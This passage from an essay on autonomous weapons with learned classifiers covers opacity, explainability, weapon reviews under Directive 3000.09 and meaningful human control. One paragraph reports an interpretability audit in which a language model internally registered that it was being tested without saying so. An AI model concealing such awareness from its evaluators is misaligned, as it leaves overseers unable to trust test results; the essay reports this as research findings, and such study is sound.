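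Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, would probably accept such a record. Wood argues that combatants may be able to use a weapon responsibly if they can reliably predict when it will work, even if they cannot say why. In air combat between fighter jets, for instance, opaque software is less likely to choose a wrong target. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* likewise holds that unpredictability should restrict how, when and where armed forces use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about all of them. This is persuasive for a missile interceptor at sea but less so for the drone, because Shaya's radar networks performed very well on held-back images and badly in new scenes. A commander who had seen only the results on held-back images would have felt able to predict how the networks would perform in new scenes.

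### A person between the output and the attack

Opacity does less damage when a person decides whether to act on the output. In Wood and Rebera's example, a security service uses an opaque system to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. An officer sees no weapon on the video and does nothing. The officer does not need to know why the system was wrong. If the same system is part of an autonomous weapon, the flag leads directly to an attack, possibly out of radio range. Users cannot easily compensate by restricting where they send the weapon, because they may not know which mistakes to guard against.

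The same check might have saved the harvester, since most people would recognise one in the picture. But the example favours human review, because the video is clear and independent of the system's conclusion. If the flag came from a pattern in phone records, the officer might have nothing to compare it with. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that a person formally in charge may be too slow, poorly informed, or prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how often people catch such errors.

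They still think human judgement can do a lot. An experienced soldier may notice something important that no one thought to put into a rule or a dataset. For example, soldiers have hesitated to shoot an enemy who was bathing or enjoying the sun, although the law allowed it. People can also apply this judgement to the system itself. Wood and Rebera compare training with an opaque system to getting to know a new colleague, learning what it does well and how to tell when it has reached its limits.

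Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource. In their view, commanders should avoid opaque systems by default. They should consider one only when they would otherwise run out of judgement for decisions they still have to make, and when simpler systems or other people cannot help. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and drones to concentrate on everything else. Wood and Rebera even suggest that someone who delegates in this way should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary.

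Judgement cannot supply everything, and Wood and Rebera present it as one layer of protection alongside technical and institutional ones. Someone without a minimal understanding of how a system works and what mistakes it might make cannot set sensible limits on it and, they say, should not deploy it. If a commander lacks the necessary character, a superior should take the decision away from them. Responsibility always stays with people, even when a machine does the task.

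Their rule permits an opaque weapon mainly when the commander is close to exhaustion, and so least able to supervise it or to assess their own tiredness. They want commanders to anticipate this point, which would help, but surprise attacks leave little time to plan.

Wood and Rebera also argue that the human abilities needed for oversight cannot be codified, since otherwise engineers could build them into the machine. Kwik and Van Engers give a reason to doubt this. A machine may be able to learn a skill from examples even if nobody can write it down as rules, as with riding a bicycle. Checking whether the machine has learned the skill may be harder.

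### Who would use an explanation?

Explainable AI research tries to make AI systems easier for people to understand, often by having the systems produce explanations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did much to start this research. The agency wanted models that are easier to explain but perform as well, and users who trust them to the right degree. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) argue for openness in the title of their paper, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. Wood is more doubtful and thinks explanations help designers and troubleshooters much more than they help the people who deploy a weapon.

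The drone example supports Wood's point. Nobody approves the strikes during its two-hour flight, so nobody would read an explanation of each label. Before the flight, a designer could use explanations to discover that the classifier confuses pipes with gun barrels, and add more pictures of harvesters. Afterwards, an investigator could use an explanation to decide whether to ground every drone with the same classifier. The commander would benefit indirectly if the designer's findings led to a warning not to use the drone during the harvest.

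Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and put less effort into working closely with the system. As an alternative, Wood points to the way an animal handler knows a dog from small cues. This approach suits a system that works beside its operator for months, but it suits the drone poorly, because the commander is not there to observe cues during the attack and the classifier may behave very differently after retraining.

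An explanation can also be wrong. One common method, feature attribution, scores each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the output and displays the scores as a heat map. A map that highlights the pipe does not prove that the pipe caused the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance results.

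Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with alternatives. For the harvester, engineers could run the same explanation method on an untrained network and see whether it also highlighted the pipe. They could also remove the pipe from the image and check whether the label changed. Kwik and Van Engers say that explanations should be accurate as well as persuasive. Accuracy matters most for an investigator, who might otherwise be persuaded to blame the wrong cause and leave the real fault in every other drone.

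### What researchers could see inside networks in 2026

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a trained network. Two leading teams have recently scaled back their ambition to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at the AI company Anthropic. Its team had long aimed to understand fully how models work, but now gives priority to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activity and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. In the terms of the table above, the team now works more for the operator and the investigator.

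Lindsey's update concerns language models, not the image classifiers that a drone might use to find vehicles, and some of the new methods depend on language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. A better reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not say so. The training did not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. An image classifier that outputs only "military" or "other"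 has no language ability to copy, so engineers would have to adapt the method considerably.

Evidence from image classifiers is more encouraging. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire in October 2026, revisits InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Its neurons are small units that each respond to some pattern in the input, and researchers had found almost none of those in the last layer easy to interpret. After changes to the network's architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible.

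Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but it counts against the view that a large learned vision component must be opaque in principle. If it holds for military classifiers, a designer might find a neuron that responds to long pipes before the drone flies, but the commander still could not learn from that how many harvesters are in the area.

### Are soldiers opaque too?

Defenders of opaque weapons can reply that commanders have always relied on soldiers whose brains nobody understands. Soldiers often judge by intuition whether an approaching civilian is a threat. They may not be able to explain that judgment, and the reasons they give afterwards may be mistaken. If armies can use soldiers without understanding their inner workings, it seems unfair to demand more of a classifier.

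The reply works against anyone who insists on a full account of the mechanism. In one respect a classifier is easier to examine than a soldier, because engineers can show it the same picture ten thousand times, changing one detail at a time. Nobody can put a soldier back in the same moment with the harvester's pipe removed.

Commanders can predict soldiers partly because they are human too and know roughly what fear, anger and lack of sleep do to people. They have no similar experience of a classifier, which may fail because of a patch of ground that a soldier would ignore. Soldiers also make varied mistakes, whereas all drones with the same classifier share the same weakness, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit every one of them.

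A soldier who shoots a farmer can be questioned, and punished if the shooting was a crime. The drone cannot be guilty of a crime, so a court must turn to the people who built, approved and released it. What they could have foreseen depends on how well they understood the classifier.

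## What happens when the weapon or its surroundings change after approval?

Officials approve the example drone based on one version of its classifier, which engineers have tested on certain vehicles in certain places. A year later, the army may be flying a different version, or the same version somewhere else. Whether the drone still has the values its designers gave it depends on what it means for a machine to have a value.

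### When does a machine embody a value?

Ibo van de Poel, who worked out the values hierarchy, and the philosopher Peter Kroes argued in 2014 that an artefact embodies a value if it meets two connected conditions. Under the design condition, its makers must have designed it for that value. Under the use condition, its proper use must serve the value because of its design. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to keep out floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it to, so it fails the design condition for killing. A badly made pacemaker fails the use condition for well-being because it doesn't help the patient, though its makers meant it to.

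"Proper use" means following the use plan, which is the designers' instructions on what an object is for and how to use it. Van de Poel and Kroes treat the use plan as part of the artefact, so two physically identical drones can embody different values. For example, a drone might embody the protection of civilians if its manual restricts it to empty desert, but might not if the manual allows it over towns.

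Embodied values differ from intended values, which designers aim for, and from realised values, which operation brings about. Suppose the drone embodies the protection of civilians, but a commander releases it outside the permitted area and it destroys a school bus. The value was not realised on that flight, though the drone may still embody it. A single flight, with or without an accident, does not prove whether a weapon is safe.

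These distinctions help an army decide what to fix. If the drone embodies the right value but its users fail to realise it in practice, the army should change its orders or training. If the designers intended a value that the drone does not embody, engineers must redesign the drone. If the drone keeps causing a harm nobody had considered, the designers need to add to their intended values.

The theory has difficulty with systematic harm that nobody designed. Under it, a recommender system that constantly spreads falsehoods does not embody untruth if nobody designed it to spread them. Van de Poel replies that once designers know about a systematic harm, they have a duty to redesign against it, and that until they do, the system fails to embody a good value. This assigns the duty to the right people, but "fails to embody a good value" still seems a weak description of a drone that keeps destroying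 harvesters.

In 2020 van de Poel extended the account to artificial agents, which are programs and robots that act autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adapt. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to change its own behaviour through these interactions. A machine that once embodied a value can disembody it by adapting so that its normal use no longer serves that value. Adaptation can also help preserve a value, because an agent that adjusts to conditions its designers did not foresee may go on serving the value where a fixed machine would fail.

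### Four kinds of change

Learning during use is the clearest threat to an embodied value. Suppose the drone's classifier keeps adjusting its parameters in flight, and treats any vehicle travelling in a column with a tank as another example of a military vehicle. On a road where families flee on tractors beside a retreating army, the classifier would learn to label tractors as military. The design condition still holds, because the engineers designed the drone to protect civilians. But the drone's own adaptation has made the use condition fail, so the drone has disembodied the value in van de Poel's sense. If a whole fleet learned this way, each drone would learn from different roads, and soon no two classifiers would be the same.

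Strictly speaking, only learning during use is adaptivity. In the other three cases, either people change the weapon or its surroundings change.

When engineers retrain the classifier between missions, they are redesigning it, so the new version must itself meet both conditions. Suppose they add pictures of tanks that the drone missed, take care to protect civilians, and still produce a version that flags more tractors. The new version fails the use condition, as the pacemaker did. If they thought only about the missed tanks, it is also doubtful that they designed the new version to protect civilians.

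A supplier's software update mainly threatens the design condition. A company that sells vision software might send all its customers a version designed to run faster or use less power, and its programmers may not know that one customer has put the software in a weapon. The updated drone might happen to spare civilians as well as before, but not because anyone designed the new component to do so.

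This case will probably become more common in the United States. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. It also directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule would prevent a silent update to the drone, but officials would still need tests to know what any update did.

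In the fourth case, the model is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change after the army fields it. The army moves the drone from farmland in summer to an industrial town in the snow, or the enemy finds out which features the classifier relies on. The drone itself is unchanged, so the design condition still holds, but the use condition fails because of distribution shift. For instance, in 2024 Russian crews in Ukraine began covering tanks with sheet metal, which made them look like moving sheds. A classifier trained on older pictures might miss such a tank, and one retrained to detect it might start to flag real sheds.

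An enemy might also want the drone to hit the wrong target. In a letter to the US Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. A country hosting American forces might then restrict their bases or flights.

Whether a frozen drone in the snow has lost an embodied value depends on its use plan. If the manual allowed use only over farmland in summer, the drone still embodies the value, and the commander has misused it. If the manual allowed use in all seasons, the drone never embodied the value across that whole range, because the designers promised more than they had achieved. A manual cannot exclude deception in the same way, because enemies routinely try to deceive. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on these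 weapons, therefore requires them to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

### Freeze the model or update it?

Engineers can prevent disembodiment by freezing the model. The drone then flies with the model they tested, but the pictures used to train it gradually go out of date. If the engineers retrain the classifier, it may fit the new conditions better, but their test results are for the old version.

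Replacing those results can take a lot of work. Suppose that the engineers want to show that the drone would wrongly attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets, and they count each meeting as one trial. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

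*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The engineers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure limit, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the drone fails once during the tests, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of about 3,000.

Even a perfect result applies only to the version that the engineers tested, under the conditions of the test. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 frames from one video of one harvester are closer to a single trial. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still pass about one time in twenty, so an army that tests many versions should expect to approve a few bad ones. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially strict, since a drone at that limit would wrongly attack about ten of the 9,900 non-military vehicles in the earlier example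 if it met them all.

An army that updated the classifier every week and ran the full 3,000-trial test each time would need about 156,000 trials a year. If the trials are stored pictures, a computer can run them quickly, and the Department of Defense's directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible". But if they are test flights, a single round of 3,000 would take 150 days at twenty flights a day.

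The engineers also have the fewest stored pictures of the conditions that made the update necessary. If they have only 300 independent trials in snow, and the new version passes them all, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1 time in 100. The commander would have to choose between the old version, which has strong evidence from other conditions, and a new version with only this limited evidence that it works in snow.

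Test results from an earlier version are some evidence that an updated version is safe, but nobody has a simple formula for how much. Defenders of frequent updates can argue that if a new version differs little from the old one and passes the same tests, it is probably about as safe. This argument is stronger for ordinary software, where engineers can often show that a change to one part leaves another part alone. It is weaker for a learned classifier because retraining can also change labels that the tests do not check.

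The army can also ground the drone, or fly it only where its old test results still apply, until engineers have tested the new version. The dilemma therefore arises only when commanders think they cannot wait. In a war they will often think so, and both updating and waiting will become riskier as the enemy changes tactics.

### What makes a state review a weapon again?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, is the main international rule on weapon reviews. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually consider the weapon's normal or expected use, which resembles the "proper use" in van de Poel and Kroes's account.

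The article lets each state choose its own procedure and does not specify when a changed weapon becomes a new one. The ICRC has long held that the duty also covers weapons that a state modifies after their first review. This is easy to apply to a rifle that an army converts to fire a different kind of bullet, but harder to apply to a classifier whose parameters all change slightly every month while its purpose and its description in the manual stay the same.

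The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires one when the military acquires, procures or modifies an autonomous weapon. It also requires a senior review, in which three high officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against incoming missiles. The example drone would need it because it hunts vehicles without supervision.

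A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if certain things "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. They are the weapon's algorithms, its intended missions, environments and targets, and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. Smaller changes need only retesting, to make sure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The four kinds of change fit these rules unevenly:

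| Change | Retesting | New senior review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning during use | Required after any change, but this change takes effect before anyone can test it | Unclear, because the directive has no separate rule for it |
| Retraining between missions | Required | Only if the new version differs substantially from the approved one |
| Supplier's update | Required | Only if the new version differs substantially from the approved one |
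| Frozen model, new terrain or enemy tactics | Required when monitoring shows a need | Clear for a modified drone, less clear for an unmodified one |

The last row is uncertain because the directive lists new environments and countermeasures as triggers for "modified versions" of a weapon. An army that sent an unmodified drone to a new region could argue that it had no modified version to review. The directive does not fully permit the move, since commanders must still use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval. But the commander, rather than the senior officials, would then have to notice that the approval no longer fits the conditions of use.

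In some ways the directive suits learned components well. It treats a change in the surroundings as a possible reason for review, which a rule about software alone would miss. It also uses the weapon the officials approved, not the previous update, as the baseline for judging each modified version. This should prevent small changes from adding up to a large one without a new review, provided someone keeps the approved version and makes the comparison.

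The weak point is the word "substantially", which the directive gives no way to measure. How many labels change on a fixed set of test pictures, and which ones, would be a better measure than the number of changed parameters, because a classifier can behave almost identically after thousands of small parameter changes and very differently after a few. The armed service that owns the weapon must first judge whether to submit it, though it can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

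The directive also requires the armed services to demonstrate, before fielding a weapon, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This makes sense, because a drone that attacks harvesters should not go months without a fix. But each correction is itself a change that needs testing, and the faster the services issue corrections, the less testing each one is likely to get.

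Legal reviews may be even harder to fit to frequent updates, because the directive requires a review for a "modification" without saying that the change must be substantial. Lawyers may face a new review each week if every retraining counts as a modification, but if none does, the part of the drone that chooses its targets can change without legal review. Either way, the lawyers would depend largely on the engineers' test results, and therefore on how many trials the engineers had time to run.

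In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The separate rules on testing and legal review would still apply. A provision drafted in the U.S. Congress would require the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, including its reasons and expected length.

Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So people outside the department cannot tell how large a change must be in practice before officials treat it as substantial.

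The American rules are changing. The directive dates from 2012, and the department had fully revised it only once, in January 2023, before the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026. The memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the triggers described here are those of the 2023 text. The yearly review would apply to the policy, not to individual weapons, so it would not by itself lead to a new examination of a drone approved in 2024.

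The memorandum calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also calls for rigorous testing. Gallego fears that speed will take priority over testing, and asked the department how it would protect soldiers and civilians if a revision shortened the tests. Congress is also considering its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that stress human judgement but largely support the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons.

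A revision may also have to specify what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose a program at headquarters tells the drone which roads to search. An update to that program could send the drone towards a refugee column without changing any of its onboard parameters. Under the 2023 directive, officials could argue that the program is not a weapon and that its update therefore needs no weapon review, but that argument would fail under CSIS's definition.

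### Were the values ever in the weapon?

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue that it is a mistake to talk of embodied and disembodied values at all, because values are abstract, social ideas whose meaning people keep reinterpreting. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to take it to require a patient's informed consent to experiments. They see no way for such an idea to be "in" code, which consists of ones and zeros. They favour a theory of co-production, in which technology and society shape each other and people give machines their meaning.

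The best example is an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it on a social network. The network auctioned each advertising slot, and young women were expensive to reach because many companies were competing to advertise to them. The bias came from the code combined with advertisers' bids and their ideas about what women buy, so nobody could have found it by reading the code alone.

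If the protection of civilians lies in what engineers, commanders, lawyers and villagers do and in what they think about the drone, not in the drone itself, then the drone cannot lose that value by adapting. What counts as protecting civilians could also change. If people came to believe that it includes sparing the farm machinery civilians depend on for food, a drone that met the old standard would fall short, even though neither its classifier nor the terrain had changed.

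Johnson and Verdicchio cite van de Poel as someone who confuses the code with the larger system around it. The criticism seems only partly fair. Van de Poel and Kroes's conditions describe a relation between what designers aimed for and what proper use brings about, so they do not require a value to be located in the machine itself, just as a dike's safety is not located in its concrete. Van de Poel's 2020 account also covers whole systems that include people and institutions. The job advertisement fits this account because the designers aimed for neutrality and the system, working as planned, did not deliver it, so the use condition was not met.

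The word "disembodied" can likewise describe a change that engineers can measure, though they can also describe that change without the word. If a drone flagged 2% of tractors before it learned in the field and 20% afterwards, it has become worse at protecting civilians, wherever one thinks values reside.

The objection still exposes a gap in the use condition, which covers whether the drone helps protect civilians but not who decides what that protection includes, or when the answer is out of date. Johnson and Verdicchio describe Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, as designed to realise the value of defending Israeli lives. People in Gaza may well understand the system differently, and no test of its interceptors could settle which view is right.

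Supporters of VSD have begun to allow for values that change. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) discusses a proposal by van de Poel and others to add a fourth, repeated step to the method's three investigations. In this step, designers ask whether a technology already in use still serves important values and whether it has raised new ones. It is therefore hard to argue that VSD as a whole treats values as fixed.

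Pozzi and Tacq also point out that many technologies have no clear starting point at which designers could have built values in. In their example, software that predicts which patients will misuse opioids grew out of simpler record-keeping systems. A drone with a classifier adapted from a commercial product would have a similar history. The people who first designed the classifier may never have considered civilians in war, so the drone's engineers may have no original concern for civilians to preserve.

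## Can a weapon with learned components be under meaningful human control?

People might still control how an army uses a weapon even if its designers cannot be sure that a learned component will keep the values they gave it. States at the UN talks broadly agree that people should keep some control over the use of force, but disagree about what makes that control meaningful. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve human control. Four days later, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had opposed a mandate for a treaty. Whatever states agree on, engineers can design for "meaningful" control only if its definition rules out some weapons.

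### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wrote such a definition with VSD in mind. They set two conditions and regard both as necessary:

- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software stand between people and the final effects.
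- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for those effects.

Both conditions come from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet stay indoors because the fear does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which soldiers act, so the weapon must respond to reasons too.

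They also borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires the right response even in circumstances that did not arise. A method of checking a target tracks the presence of children if it would reveal them whenever they were there and would not report them when they were absent. The weapon must then act differently depending on whether children are present.

Tracing does not require anyone to be in control at the moment of the attack. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander could be responsible for a strike that the example drone carries out an hour after its release.

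A person with a stop button, on the other hand, may satisfy neither condition. Suppose an operator watches the drone's video, and the drone attacks five seconds after flagging a vehicle. The operator has a strong reason to spare a combine harvester but sees a red box around a blurred shape and can't tell that it is one. The drone therefore attacks harvesters and troop carriers alike, so its behaviour does not track the operator's reason. Tracing also fails if the operator doesn't know which vehicles the classifier confuses and nobody who knows feels responsible for the strikes. A clearer picture, more time and better training could give the operator real control with the same button.

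Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how such a gap can open even when no one intends harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, and in this case no one does both.

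Meaningful control does not make a weapon good. If a commander knows that a drone cannot recognise ambulances and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the drone is under control and the commander is guilty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter reading, which requires a system to respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just the reasons they act on. On that reading, the commander's drone is not under meaningful human control. The looser reading seems more useful to a court, which needs to find that the commander was in control.

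### Control through planning and design

Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, looks for control at two levels, military planning and engineering design. For the planning level, he relies on the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who described a routine air strike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the ICRC's blog. An F-16 pilot must bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The mission runs as follows:

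1. Briefing: the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended choice of bombs, the aim point and the weather forecast.
2. Find: the pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, following coordinates that are already in the aircraft's computer.
3. Fix: a pilot would normally identify the target with sensors at this point. Here the weather hides it, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and on the staff who approved the target.
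4. Track: the compound does not move, so the pilot just keeps flying.
5. Target: intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already considered the law and the risk to civilians. The pilot only has to load the target data, and may have permission to strike without asking again.
6. Engage: the computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself.
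7. Assess: the pilot reports the hit, but others may have to find out what the bomb destroyed.

The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence or analyses the law. One could argue that the pilot makes no real decision by pressing a switch at a computer's suggestion, or that the pilot does decide, because he or she knows the target and what the bomb will do to it. Ekelhof thinks we should instead ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its important decisions, because many people share control over the strike.

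*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. An air force can therefore control a campaign even if its pilots control very little.

Ekelhof's example is good evidence that control need not lie with the person who fires, but it is less helpful to defenders of the example drone. People had examined and approved that particular compound before the F-16 took off, so replacing the pilot with a machine would remove very little human judgement from the mission. With the drone, people approve an area, a period and a class of vehicle before takeoff, and nobody ever looks at the vehicle it destroys.

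Umbrello's second level, design, is meant to fill gaps that planning leaves. He takes its requirements from tracking and tracing. He wants people who plan operations to join the design team, because planners need to know what a weapon can do to choose one sensibly, and designers can't make it respond to the right reasons without knowing how planners will use it.

Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic, and might increase human control, if a weapon meets strict conditions at both levels. He argues that no weapon is fully autonomous in the sense critics fear, because military plans constrain it as they constrain a soldier. He also argues that a weapon is not necessarily out of control when it kills civilians, because planners may have expected some deaths and lawfully accepted them as proportionate. If it kills more than they accepted, investigators can look for the failure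 in its design and use.

Umbrello does not call for anyone to build such weapons, and his conclusion is weaker than the word "unproblematic" suggests. He shows that autonomy is not in itself an obstacle to meaningful human control, but his conclusion depends almost entirely on strict conditions that a weapon with learned components might never meet.

He also admits that planning may not give enough control when an engagement changes as it unfolds, which he expects mainly with ground weapons. He hopes that better design can make up for this, and suggests that any ban should distinguish between ground, air and naval weapons. The example drone is an air weapon, but its engagements change too, because it searches for moving vehicles that nobody has picked out in advance. Whether the target is fixed or still to be found seems to matter more than whether the weapon operates in the air or on the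 ground.

### Do the designers understand the classifier?

Umbrello accepts that a commander with a stop button and a live display may still not know why a weapon acts as it does, and would then fail to satisfy the tracing condition. But he replies that designers, programmers or the state "may very well understand" what happens inside the black box, and that they would then have meaningful control.

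This reply works for much hand-written software, but it is hard to reconcile with a paper he had published two months earlier. In it, Umbrello and van de Poel warned that learning systems may develop features their designers did not foresee and perhaps could not have. The two papers are compatible only if designers can understand a classifier after training it. Testing might reveal some of what the classifier has learned, but tests mostly provide statistical estimates of how often it fails.

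There is a good case that statistical knowledge is enough for tracing, because the condition concerns capabilities and possible effects, not inner workings. Doctors were responsible for the aspirin they prescribed during the roughly seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Gunners know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich likewise accepts that commanders may control only the probability of an outcome.

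Amoroso and Tamburrini give the best answer to Himmelreich in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. A commander who relies on probabilities must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the expected one in every relevant way. That confidence is hard to justify in a crowded, changing place. Learned systems also make mistakes that no person would expect. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

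Averages can hide such mistakes. Suppose that the drone's classifier passes all 3,000 trials in the earlier example, but only 30 of them involve combine harvesters. For harvesters alone, the highest failure rate *p* that the engineers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.095

The classifier could therefore fail on nearly one harvester in ten and still produce the same perfect result. A commander who knows only the overall figure does not understand what the drone might do during the August harvest.

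Statistical knowledge can probably satisfy the tracing condition if engineers break it down by vehicle and setting, if it covers the place where the commander sends the drone, and if someone who has it accepts responsibility for the strikes. A single error rate in a manual would not be enough.

### Does a classifier respond to the right reasons?

Tracking raises a different problem, because a classifier can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. To track wolves, a classifier would also have to be right about a husky in snow and a wolf on grass. Researchers deliberately caused this flaw by choosing photographs in which only the wolves had snow, but Shaya's radar networks apparently came to rely on the background without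 anyone arranging it.

Defenders of the drone can say that better tests solve this. Tracking concerns how a system would respond, and engineers can test this by changing the snow and the animal separately. A thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for systems that work with probabilities, if people set a reasonable threshold of reliability. If the drone spares harvesters in mud and on grass, in summer and winter, with their pipes folded and extended, its defenders can fairly ask what further evidence a critic could want.

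A critic can answer that testers vary only the factors they think of. The tracking condition requires the weapon's responsiveness to be demonstrable, so a classifier that happens to respond correctly everywhere would still fail the condition if nobody could show that it does. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific uses of machine learning, that the tracking condition does not hold if people cannot establish that a system meets the relevant standards.

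The critic's better argument is that vehicle types are not moral reasons, so even a perfect classifier would ignore a crew's surrender. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. The drone might correctly follow its instruction to destroy armoured vehicles and still defeat the commander's purpose, for instance by attacking a column on its way to surrender.

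People can make up for some of a system's missing responsiveness by choosing where to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't handle cyclists safely could remain under meaningful human control on a road closed to cyclists. An army could likewise restrict the drone to a desert without civilians. The drone would then not encounter harvesters or apartment blocks, but it could still encounter surrendering crews. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the drone would fail the tracking condition over farmland and come much closer to meeting it over the desert.

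### Matching control to the weapon and the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one standard of control can suit every weapon. They criticise a Dutch government proposal under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Control at the planning stage may be enough for targets known in advance, but not for a weapon that searches for targets while conditions change. Israel's Harpy, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and in that time the enemy could move a radar next to a school. A ban on all autonomy would be too broad, because it would include missile defences that few people object to.

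Instead, they begin with what people must contribute. A person must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, someone must be answerable under criminal law, and moral agents, not machines, must make decisions about people's lives. The amount of control this requires depends on what the weapon attacks and why, where it operates, and how it works. They express the result as "if-then" rules that assign each use of a weapon to one of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

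| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
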